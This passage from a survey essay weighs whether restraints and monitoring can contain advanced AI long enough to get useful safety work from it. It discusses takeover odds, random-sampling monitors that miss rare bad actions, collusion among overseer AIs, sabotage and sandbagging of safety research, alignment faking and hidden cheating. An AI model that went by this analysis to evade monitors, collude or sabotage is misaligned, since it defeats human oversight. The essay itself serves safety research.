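*On Controllability of AI*, although pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. An actual restraint doesn't have to judge every program correctly, because it can refuse any program it cannot verify. Refusing some safe programs makes the system less useful but doesn't breach containment. For example, overseers could run T in isolation for a million steps and reject HaltHarm if T had not stopped by then. The proof also assumes that the program can take some harmful action,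 and restraints often work by removing such actions.

A problem that has no general solution can still be solvable in many cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, it was still unknown whether about 40 candidate programs with five internal states would ever stop. By 2024, an online group of researchers and amateurs had settled all of them with a computer-checked proof.

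Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the AI to programs that people can verify. They objected that verification works only for very limited programs, such as those that schedule trains, while an AI that is to help with epidemics or climate change needs to take in the state of the world. This objection is about usefulness, so how strong it is depends on the task. If overseers ask an AI for a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can check the proof line by line, however intelligent the AI is, and the overseers don't need to predict everything the AI might do.

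## The view that restraints can hold long enough to get useful help

Chalmers and Bostrom wanted restraints to give people time to study an AI. More recent critics want the restrained AI to do much of the safety work itself. They think earlier writers concentrated on AIs that can do almost anything and neglected less capable ones, which might do excellent safety research and still be unable to defeat everyone watching them. Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest statement of this position in a series of essays he began in 2025.

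### The neglected middle of the scale

A year earlier, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith had argued that the classic case for expecting an AI takeover, made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depends heavily on assuming that an AI could take over the world very easily, in many different ways, and with near-certain success. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and if it has qualms about one route to power, it can choose another. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough to make it act.

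A weaker AI has to consider its odds, and Carlsmith's account of its choice fits into a short formula. Let S be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps along the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, C the value of its best cooperative option, and p its chance of success. A rational AI attempts a takeover only if pS + (1 − p)F is greater than C, which means

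p > (C − F) / (S − F)

If S is 100, C is 60 and F is 0, the AI will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. Restraints that cut its chance from 90 to 50 per cent would deter it, even though they would fail half the time if it did try. Overseers can also raise C by offering the AI something it wants, such as its own computing power. Carlsmith expects such offers to work best on weaker AIs, since a dominant one could take what people had offered.

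Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has made one, then C is 0.999 on a scale where certainty is worth 1 and losing the paperclip is worth 0. The AI should therefore attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent. Carlsmith points out that even a 1 per cent risk of losing the paperclip would make a takeover much less appealing.

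This is less reassuring if the AI gains little from cooperating. One commenter on the essay guessed that an AI with bad goals would see almost no value in it. If C is 5, the AI will try once its chance of success is above 5 per cent. The commenter also expected it to prefer plans that look harmless while they shift power toward it. Overseers can't easily rule out a low C, because C depends on the AI's goals, and they use restraints because they are unsure of those goals.

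In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith complained that researchers had focused too much on two ideals: an AI with goals so good that people could trust it with any amount of power, and restraints so strong that the AI's goals wouldn't matter. Societies achieve neither ideal with people. They prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

He added that somewhat weaker AIs will already exist when the first superintelligence arrives, and that its developers may have used them to strengthen its restraints. This is a fair reply to Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's AI in the basement, since the keepers in those examples have no AI to help them. But it assumes that the weaker AIs helped honestly.

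### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls the useful range of AI capability the "sweet spot". The most advanced AIs in this range are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to deal with AI risk, but given people's countermeasures, no attempt by these AIs to disempower humanity would have more than a trivial chance of success.

This is the window between U and B, except that B is now the level at which AIs could take power from humanity. Escaping from a company's computers may not be enough to do that. If an AI could escape but people would reliably find it and shut it down, it would still be in the sweet spot. Developers can therefore widen the sweet spot by making the rest of the world harder to attack, for instance with better computer security and faster vaccine production.

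Carlsmith also has a broader idea of useful help than Yudkowsky, who doubted that a system weak enough to restrain could do anything decisive. Carlsmith thinks a very large number of smaller actions could together have the same effect as a decisive one. Besides doing safety research, AIs might prove that important software is secure, look for escaped AIs, or help rival governments find agreements that each can verify. If modest gains in many areas are enough, U is lower than if one system had to transform the situation by itself.

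AIs already do small parts of this work, such as checking other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. That is evidence that restrained systems can help with safety, but not that they can improve it radically.

The resulting plan is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and get the AIs to put their full ability into safety work. Carlsmith associates this kind of strategy with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, though he is not sure they would endorse his framing.

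Staying in the sweet spot means slowing AI development down. Carlsmith argues that if developers can slow down only once, this may be the best time to do it. If they slow down earlier, they have weaker AIs to help them use the time, and if they wait until later, they are working with AIs that could take over. But he admits that people are right to be skeptical of a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment, because racing builds momentum and an earlier slowdown might have made the later one easier by giving companies and governments practice.

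Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AIs there could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. They can still do useful safety work if developers have learned by then to give them good enough goals. The danger is greater when AIs have more routes to power, when the routes are easier, and when fewer AIs would have to work together. Restraints therefore remain worth having even when they can't close off every route. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of taking over and one with a 99 per cent chance are both in the spicy zone, but if C is 60 in the example above, only the second would try.

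Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether people will benefit from a sweet spot. It may not exist, or people may fail to get good work out of the AIs in it. It may also be too brief to matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their AIs twice as quickly, they have half as long to use each one for safety research.

### Plans that people cannot recognize

Carlsmith says restraints fail because an advanced AI may use "superhuman strategies", which are plans that people could not have thought of themselves or could not recognize as harmful while the AI is carrying them out. Overseers who don't think of a plan can't block it in advance, but they may still stop it partway if they recognize the harm. If they don't recognize it, they may watch every step and let the plan succeed. Vinge's "helpful advice" works this way, since the masters read every word of it.

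On this view, restraints fail once an AI is so capable that its overseers, even with help, cannot recognize its harmful plans in progress. That point may be well above human ability. An AI might be much better than its overseers at inventing plans and still need to take a step that any of them would recognize as harmful, such as copying itself to an outside computer. Carlsmith writes that the problem of superhuman strategies "goes away" if people can detect all of an AI's strategies.

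People usually find it easier to recognize a plan than to think of it, which gives oversight an advantage over fixed barriers. A barrier has to withstand every plan an AI system might try, while an overseer only has to notice the one it is trying now. Carlsmith illustrates the limits of this advantage with a skilled robber hired to protect a museum painting from an equally skilled one. The defender could have thought of any single way to steal it, but there are too many to block, and most of them look innocent until it is too late.

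Overseers may also fail to stop a plan that they would have recognized, because they can't check everything. Suppose they check one action in a thousand, chosen at random, and the AI needs five bad actions to escape. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999 to the fifth power, or about 99.5 per cent. If the AI needs 1,000 bad actions, they have a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one. Even then, they may discover the plan too late, like the driver in Wiener's example, if the AI takes all 1,000 actions overnight and the reviewer arrives in the morning.

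The AI may also work against its overseers. It might fail tests on purpose, as Bostrom warned, and an AI meant to help with oversight might approve actions it knows to be harmful. Catching this is harder because people understand so little of what happens inside modern AI systems. Carlsmith considers cost and delay less fundamental than these problems, since developers can buy more computing power and use automated overseers to check more actions faster.

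How much AI assistance raises the breaking level depends on whether overseers can trust the AIs that provide it. Carlsmith counts an AI as trusted if people can safely assume that it isn't scheming against them, and gives GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, as an example. A second copy of the AI under observation is untrusted. If people and trusted AIs together can recognize strategies that people alone would miss, the breaking level rises. If the overseers have to rely on untrusted AIs, those AIs might cooperate with the one they are watching in ways that people can't recognize, which would bring back the original problem. Carlsmith calls relying on such help "extremely dicey".

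All this explains how restraints could fail, but not how capable an AI would have to be to defeat them. The sampling figures are simple arithmetic, but Carlsmith's claim that a roughly human-level AI would have a more limited range of superhuman strategies is a judgment. He concedes that such an AI might still have some that people could not detect, especially since its abilities would probably be uneven. Developers can test their restraints by asking a team of people and AIs to defeat them. If the team succeeds, the restraints are too weak. If it fails, the developers learn much less, because the AI they are worried about may be more capable than the team or may think of something the team did not.

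### Where others draw the line

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for AI safety, covers AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It explicitly leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. The company could still hope to find overseers as able as an AI exactly at the 99th percentile, but the AI would have the advantage of working much faster and in many copies. Shah and colleagues note that this advantage alone might produce results beyond anything people achieve.

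The limit describes what the plan covers, and Shah and colleagues do not say that restraints fail above it. They see no fundamental obstacle to AI exceeding human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens. The plan starts with training the AI to have the right goals. In case that fails, developers would also limit the AI's permissions and monitor it closely, as they would with an employee who may be disloyal.

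They justify the limit by assuming that AI progress is roughly continuous, so general capabilities should not jump far ahead unless inputs such as computing power and research effort do too. If so, today's plan needs to cover only the next few increases in scale, and developers can test and revise it as they go. Progress could still be very fast under this assumption, since AI could speed up research until each increase takes little time.

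Past AI progress gives some support to the assumption that capability rises smoothly, but an AI's behavior could still change suddenly. Bostrom's treacherous turn can happen even under smooth progress, because a small increase in capability may be enough for the AI to conclude that it would win.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of their team's overall vision. In an interview that a reader posted as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah said the team's planning horizon is often between three months and five years. Shah explained that its goal is not to know how to align superintelligence "or else do nothing".

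Another way to draw the line is by the extra effort developers need to make an AI safe, sometimes called a safety tax. This effort may be greatest at mild or moderate superintelligence and fall after that. AIs about as capable as people would struggle to build up much power. They could hardly run a leading AI laboratory in secret, for example, because it would need an enormous amount of computing power. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, earlier AIs may have worked out how to build minds that are safe by design.

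In between, AIs would already be dangerous, but the theory might not be ready. AI may also automate capabilities work before safety work, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

If this is right, the hardest period comes soon after the sweet spot, and whatever restrained AIs achieve before then is especially valuable. The safety tax would fall at the highest capability levels mainly because of better knowledge of how to build safe minds, not because restraints would start to work again. The predicted peak is a judgment, since nobody has measured the safety tax at capability levels that AI hasn't reached yet.

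### Why superintelligence would still need good goals

Carlsmith largely agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about the largest capability gaps. He writes that developers' reliance on restraints "should be temporary" and that by the time they build full superintelligences, they will probably need a mature science of shaping AI goals as well. To anticipate or recognize a superintelligence's strategies, overseers would need roughly superintelligent help that they could trust. He allows that defenders may have such a large advantage in some settings that weaker AIs could restrain a stronger one, but he does not want anyone's safety to depend on it.

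Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about who should work out how to give AIs good goals. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) think that people have to make radical progress on this before AI can help safely. They also think that this progress will require people with enhanced intelligence, and that AI development should pause in the meantime.

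In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith replies that there may not be enough time. He now works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. He expects that biologically enhancing human brains and then having the enhanced people do the research would take more than a decade. He thinks an international agreement to restrict computing power could hold off the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts the agreement could last for decades. AIs could do far more research in those few years than humans, because human researchers are scarce and slow. The shortage of time is a good reason to try to use restrained AIs, but it does not make them safer or more capable.

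## The view that well-equipped overseers never face a fatal gap

Writers more optimistic than Carlsmith expect society to have superintelligent help with oversight by default. They argue that by the time anyone builds a very powerful AI, companies, governments and security teams will already be using many other systems of similar ability. The relevant gap would then be between one AI and a whole society equipped with AI, and it could stay small no matter how far the AI exceeds an unaided person. In the notation used earlier, B would keep pace with AI capability.

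### Superhuman services

Drexler gave a detailed account of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), 26 years after Vinge attacked his confidence in rules and barriers. He thought earlier writers were wrong to picture advanced AI as a mind with its own goals. Developers build AI systems to perform tasks, and AI is doing a growing share of that work. Drexler expected this to lead to a collection of services that could together do nearly any task at a superhuman level, including developing new services. In his view, a general-purpose agent is one product developers could make, but they wouldn't need it to get the benefits of superintelligence.

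Drexler's main example was machine translation. To translate superbly, a system would have to know about chemistry, sport, history and human motives, but this knowledge would not give it anything to do except translate. Drexler thought that broad knowledge was harmless in itself if the task was narrow, whereas Chalmers and Bostrom had worried about what a confined AI might learn about people.

Translation shows that a system can have wide knowledge and still perform a narrow task, but Drexler left open how many other tasks are like it. Defending a company's network, for instance, involves acting over long periods against an opponent who adapts. He also wrote that general-purpose agents offered "no compelling value" over services, but developers have since put much effort into building them. He restated *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, after large language models had arrived,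 and still held that a superintelligence could consist of many AI systems working together.

### Why the systems might not conspire

AI systems that check each other's work might also cover for each other. To address this worry, Drexler assumed that each system was superintelligent and might want to deceive people, then described an arrangement in which the systems would find it hard to work together to deceive them.

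Several differently trained systems propose answers to a question, and several others look for faults in those answers. The overseers use fixed copies that keep no memory of earlier questions, and they give each copy only the information its task requires.

Collusion is easiest among a few similar parties who deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if someone defects. Drexler's arrangement removes all of these advantages. It uses many different systems, most of their actions are hidden from one another, and a single critic can ruin a plot by exposing it. He thought the arrangement would take little extra effort, because developers who only wanted better answers would also use competing proposals and a variety of critics.

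A superintelligence might still work out that similar systems exist and cooperate with them without communicating. Drexler replied that an AI capable of this would also work out that some of the other systems are unlike it and have the job of catching it, so it should conclude that collusion is too risky.

The protection this gives depends on how different the critics are. Suppose each of ten critics independently has a 50 per cent chance of not reporting a harmful answer. The chance that none of them reports it is about 0.1 per cent. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in their shared training stops all of them from reporting it, the total is just over 5 per cent, and adding a hundred more critics with the same training would not bring it below 5 per cent. Such a flaw is a realistic possibility because developers train many of their systems on much the same text by similar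 methods.

### A world that prepares first

Bostrom had written that a superintelligence might have "superpowers" at tasks such as hacking or strategic planning. Drexler pointed out that, by Bostrom's definition, an AI has a superpower at a task only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have any given superpower at a time. An AI may be enormously better at hacking than anyone is today and still not have a hacking superpower, if its opponents have improved as much.

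Drexler therefore wanted society to use superhuman services to prepare before anyone built dangerous agents. Some services would design attacks and others defenses, in simulations that deliberately favored the attackers. Governments would then deploy the best defenses with resources to spare, monitor what untrusted parties could physically do, and block threats as they arose. He argued that people could then live alongside superintelligent agents that did not share their values.

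He noted that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. Such a proof is strong evidence against the idea that enough intelligence can break into anything. But it covers only the properties and hardware specified in it, so it might not rule out the subtle physical leak that Bostrom described.

The plan also depends on the defenders preparing in time. Drexler admitted that a wide gap could open between the leading developer and everyone else if progress accelerated steeply and relied on tools that the leader kept private. The leader's AI might then have a superpower before the rest of the world had prepared. He called his account of a prepared world an abstract sketch, and it doesn't show that governments would agree to the surveillance it requires.

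### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligent services. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment, and they would let capability grow while limiting how much power it brings. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop growing capability from giving an AI more power, so they work on the AI's goals to keep that power from leading to a loss of control.

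In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject superintelligence as a basis for planning because they think it misdescribes where human power comes from. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare an AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent. For the same reason, they object to diagrams like Yudkowsky's line of intelligence. They also doubt that AI will far outdo trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

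The comparison could fail in tasks like chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person playing with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. The pair is as strong as the program only because the program chooses the moves, so the partnership would be worth very little if the person had reason to distrust the program. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess. If they are wrong about computer security or AI research, people with AI may not be much better overseers than people without it.

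The controls they recommend are mostly ordinary ones. They don't want a person to approve every action, since the person would soon approve things without looking or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer these methods:

- audits before a system goes into use, and monitoring afterwards
- circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold
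- "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires
- actions that people can reverse
- simpler and more reliable AI systems that watch more capable ones

For example, a company might let an AI pay its bills, but only to known suppliers, up to a fixed amount, and after a day's delay in which an employee can cancel the payment. The AI could be brilliant at accounting and still have very little power.

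In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect competition to encourage good control, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and became the safety leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind.

But a crash is easy to see, and the hardest AI to control might cause no crashes until it was ready to act. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because it had been told to hurry would soon be sent back for repair. An AI capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers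 can examine an AI's internals and use other AIs to detect lies. These methods may be enough, but that depends on how well they work as the capability gap grows, which researchers have begun to measure.

They also exclude military AI from their argument, and they say they do not know what would come after the world they describe, in which AI is much more advanced than today's. Their confidence in ordinary controls therefore does not extend to the largest gaps that Vinge and Chalmers had in mind.

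### Relative power and the missing AGI moment

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he predicted that AI would reach roughly human-level technical ability within two to four years and become superhuman in a growing number of ways. But he denied that there is any absolute level of intelligence at which a single hostile AI means doom.

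Barak's example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Two hundred years ago, a state with those weapons might have ruled the world. Today North Korea is poor and isolated, because other states are much stronger. The example supports his point about relative power, though it also shows that a hostile party can remain dangerous for decades when nobody can disarm it.

Barak simplifies by measuring intelligence in units of computing power, which people can use for attack, defense or neutral purposes such as profit. Suppose defenders have 100 times as much as attackers. Even if each unit is five times as effective in attack as in defense, the defenders still have an advantage of 20 to 1. Whether that is enough depends on how easy it is to cause a catastrophe. One commenter on the essay suggested that technology keeps increasing the number of people a single malicious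 person can kill. Barak expects that if well-behaved AIs have most of the computing power, they will discover new dangers first and give people time to prepare.

Barak also doubts that AI will reach general human-level ability, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), at a single moment. AI is better at some tasks than others, and industries adopt it at different speeds, so people may recognize the change only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. Such a gradual change makes a sudden fatal gap less likely, but it also counts against Carlsmith's plan to pause in a "sweet spot" and have AI do the safety work. Barak thinks by the time an AI is a superhuman safety researcher, companies will already be using AI in many places where it could do great harm. He would rather reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety throughout.

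Barak expects no single brilliant solution, so he recommends defense in depth, meaning several imperfect layers of protection that each catch some of what the others miss. Some layers have to be ready in advance. For instance, a new way to find software flaws is of little use unless companies already have a secure way to send out fixes. Even then, people can be slow to act. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

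Barak emphasizes detection more than prevention. An attacker needs to get past a preventive barrier only once but has to avoid detection at every step. This partly answers the old argument that an AI needs to succeed only once, provided that the detection system can identify what the AI is doing and someone can respond in time.

### If only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence

The main objection to all this is that the overseers' helpers may be as dangerous as the AI they are watching. Carlsmith states it as a hypothesis: only another superintelligent agent can keep a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which means a position strong enough to take over the world. The argument then goes as follows:

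1. People need superintelligent agents to restrain a superintelligent agent.
2. If all these agents worked together, they could take over.
3. People are therefore safe only as long as the agents don't coordinate against them.
4. It would probably be very hard to stop such agents from coordinating.

Even agents that never coordinated could bring about a disaster if each of them separately stopped obeying people.

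Carlsmith finds the hypothesis plausible because of superhuman strategies, but not certain, since weaker defenders may sometimes have a large enough advantage. He also does not think it is obviously impossible to stop superintelligent agents from coordinating.

Drexler answers that the defenders can be bounded services instead of agents, and that people can prevent them from colluding. This is a good answer to a conspiracy that one honest critic could expose, but it is weaker if the defenders share a flaw, because they could then all fail without colluding. In a September 2026 note about AI and research, Narayanan observed that everyone uses the same or similar models, which makes their ideas more alike. He was worried about scientific progress, but a society that relies on a few similar models for its defense would also lack the variety that Drexler's arrangement needs.

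Barak partly concedes the objection. He wrote that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed". Safety then requires well-behaved superintelligences to outweigh the others, and he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make AI follow its instructions reliably enough. If so, the restraints on a hostile AI are only as reliable as the AIs that enforce them. Yudkowsky could accept that and still say that someone must first solve the problem of goals.

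### Qualifications in 2026

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still preferred strengthening society's defenses to restricting access to powerful AI. They argued that automated tools had for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that defenders had benefited because they could use the same tools and knew their own systems better. But they conceded that AI cyberattacks might upset this balance again and that the change would not be smooth by default. They considered schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. Even in a society with excellent defensive AI, an attacker can target a hospital that has none.

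Narayanan has also become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with little or no human help. In their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. Narayanan (2026) said in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

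In the September note, Narayanan argued that people can stay in control without approving every task, as long as they take part at enough points in the overall process to oversee it. He said a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successors, could remove those points. He still doubts that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, but he considers it a better target for regulation than any threshold of computing power.

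## Can a system be both safely restrained and useful enough to matter?

Anyone who hopes to get decisive help from a restrained AI must assume that the useful level, U, lies below the breaking level, B. Yudkowsky denied this in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism he posted in June 2022, arguing that an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to prevent a disaster.

### The missing weak act

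Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer could build an AI able to destroy the world, five others could do the same. He argued that a developer who builds only a harmless system leaves that danger in place. He compared such a system to a sponge, which is safe but won't stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later.

Someone therefore has to use an AI to stop everyone else, which Yudkowsky called a "pivotal act". His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He didn't recommend this, but offered it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be.

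Yudkowsky argued that people can't do anything like this unaided, because other people of about the same ability would oppose them. The AI would have to do things that its makers could not have worked out. An AI that capable is no longer safe just because it is weak, and its makers can't confine its ability to the approved task, since any program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He concluded that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, which means that B lies below U. The makers would have to run an AI that could kill everyone, and rely on having designed it not to.

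However, it may still be possible to restrain an AI that is too strong to be harmless, just as a zoo can hold a tiger. Yudkowsky partly addressed this in an aside, writing that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape just by producing outputs that people look at, especially if it had learned from terabytes of internet text. He may be right, but that gives little reason to think the same of an AI roughly as able as a good researcher. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI at that level could do enough to matter.

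A safely restrained system might be useful enough to matter because of how much work it could do. Suppose a developer runs 12,000 copies of an AI that is no cleverer than a good researcher but works 50 times as fast. In two months they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work, which would take 12,000 people more than eight years. People could have done any single piece of that work, but not all of it in time. An AI can therefore be very useful without having ideas that are beyond its makers. This doesn't prove that U is below B, because the same speed would also help the AI escape, as it helped Vinge's prisoner.

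### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave another reason for pessimism in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Until an AI becomes able to kill everyone, they argue, people can watch their safety methods fail and try again. After that, the methods have to work the first time, on a kind of AI that nobody has tested them on. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

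Restrained AIs would do their research before any AI was strong enough to defeat its overseers. Even if that research produced good methods for shaping an AI's goals, overseers could try them only on the weaker AIs available at that point.

*AGI Ruin* explains that the methods might then fail because a more intelligent AI has options that a weaker one lacked. A problem may therefore first appear at a dangerous level of intelligence, or return after developers thought they had fixed it. Bostrom's treacherous turn is one such problem.

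Yudkowsky also tried to estimate how many problems would appear late. Lacking better information, he guessed that AIs would start deceiving their programmers about when a typical problem of superintelligence appears, so about half of the problems would appear later. But an AI can start deceiving people long before it is able to kill them, so some of these later problems might still appear while mistakes are survivable.

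The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but disagreed that they can learn little before it. Researchers can study deception in weak AIs, and if they solve it, they can then observe the other problems. He also saw no reason to expect a sudden leap between safe and dangerous training, since developers can keep training and testing an AI as it gradually becomes more capable.

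Later experiments give some support to both of them. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues got Anthropic's model Claude to fake having the goals its developers wanted. Researchers could then study this kind of deception in a model that posed no threat to humanity. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it, the kind of false fix that Yudkowsky feared.

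### Many contributions instead of one

Christiano's most important objection was to the pivotal act itself. He shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about the largest gaps, and thought people would have very little chance of controlling incredibly powerful AIs with bad goals. But he also thought, as Carlsmith later did, that many smaller contributions from weaker AIs could greatly reduce the risk. These AIs could speed up alignment research (research on getting AIs to do what people intend), produce convincing evidence of the danger, and compete for the resources that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow.

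Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes 20,000 researcher-years. A thousand researchers would need 20 years. If restrained AIs made each researcher ten times as productive, the work would take two years, which is less than the three-year window in the earlier example.

Christiano expected this help to arrive gradually. AIs would make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas and finding faults in them, well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could do that, they could also greatly speed up alignment research.

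Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, took a similar position in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody had named a weak pivotal act, but argued that many institutions could together bring about the same outcome. He thought this would be safer than one laboratory planning to do it alone, because of how other laboratories and the military might react to such a plan. He acknowledged that the joint approach would require solving many coordination problems.

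These replies weaken Yudkowsky's argument considerably, because his failure to find a weak pivotal act matters much less if nobody needs one. But the replies hold only if the work can be divided into pieces that restrained AIs can do. If safety depends on one insight that only a dangerously capable AI could have, many smaller contributions would not replace it.

### Why the help might fail

Carlsmith, who shares Christiano's hope, names three main difficulties. People may be unable to tell whether the AIs' safety work is any good. The AIs may sabotage safety work in particular. And by the time AIs can help much, they may already be able to do dangerous things, such as take over.

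The checking problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Work that aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test, is the easiest to check. Carlsmith also thinks people are fairly good at judging what he calls normal science, in which they can run experiments or check the mathematics. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include philosophy and deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that a new AI is safe.

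Christiano argued that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. This is clearly true of mathematical proofs, but much less clear for philosophical arguments.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first, then using it to develop better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the AI to reproduce those results. A method that worked there might also help people judge safety arguments they can't assess directly.

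*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AIs are not trying to deceive anyone. The research has to produce an overall estimate of how likely the next AI is to be scheming against people. Human judgment on such questions has systematic flaws, so errors could go unnoticed, and people could combine correct results into an overconfident estimate. Better restraints would not help, because the AIs would already be trying to do the research well.

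Sabotage makes the checking problem worse. An AI with bad goals might do good work on making AI more capable but poor work on making it safe, and its overseers might conclude that it had no talent for safety research. Christiano doubted that AIs would hide their abilities for long, because training favors systems that do impressive-looking work. His argument is reassuring only where people can recognize good work, which is harder in conceptual research.

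The UK AI Security Institute has begun to test whether models sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) have models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They also examine whether the models can tell a test from real use, since a model that can tell the difference might behave well only in tests.

One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that, even without sabotage, AI may help capabilities research more than safety research, because developers can judge capabilities by results such as revenue. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a preprint, predicts that automated research will speed up capabilities much more than alignment. If so, a restrained AI could be extremely useful and still make the situation worse, by raising the rate of AI progress more than it raised B.

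On dangerous options, Carlsmith argues that U should not come after B. He expects any AI that could take control from people to be able to do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, partly because it would eventually need to make its own successors share its goals. Developers would then probably have AIs with the necessary research ability for some time before any AI could take over. This is plausible, but an AI that was brilliant at hacking and mediocre at research could be an exception. Even if the research ability comes first, developers still have to get the AI to do honest work.

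### How much of the work a restrained AI can do

Some critics think an AI smart enough to solve alignment but too weak to rebel is close to a contradiction. An AI that spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AIs is likely to notice that its own differ from what its makers wanted, which would give it a reason not to solve the problem for them.

The critics are probably right that such an AI would understand its own motives, but the case for restraints doesn't require it to be ignorant of them. Overseers can assume the AI knows its goals differ from theirs and still try to make good work its best option.

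Supporters of this approach concede that restrained AIs probably can't take over all of the safety work. If they did, people would no longer be checking whether the next AI was safe. AIs with bad goals could then approve a successor that shared those goals, and the restraints on the first AIs would hardly matter. Full automation is therefore safe only if the AIs can be trusted, so people should expect to hand over only part of the work to AIs they don't trust.

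That part might not be enough. In the earlier example, suppose people have to do a tenth of the 20,000 researcher-years without AI help. A thousand researchers would need two years for that tenth and 1.8 years for the rest, so they would finish after 3.8 years, when the three-year window had already closed. More productive AIs could shorten only the 1.8 years.

Supporters therefore hope to use restrained AIs to make somewhat more capable ones trustworthy, and then hand the rest of the work to those. Critics answer that this is circular, because people who could give an AI good goals would not need its help. Carlsmith replies that a trustworthy AI researcher at the level of top human experts is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, and is probably much easier. It would have to make an honest effort at the research, but it wouldn't have to be safe at every level of power. If he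 is right, the plan is not circular, though even the easier task may be too hard to finish in time.

### What the Navier–Stokes proof shows

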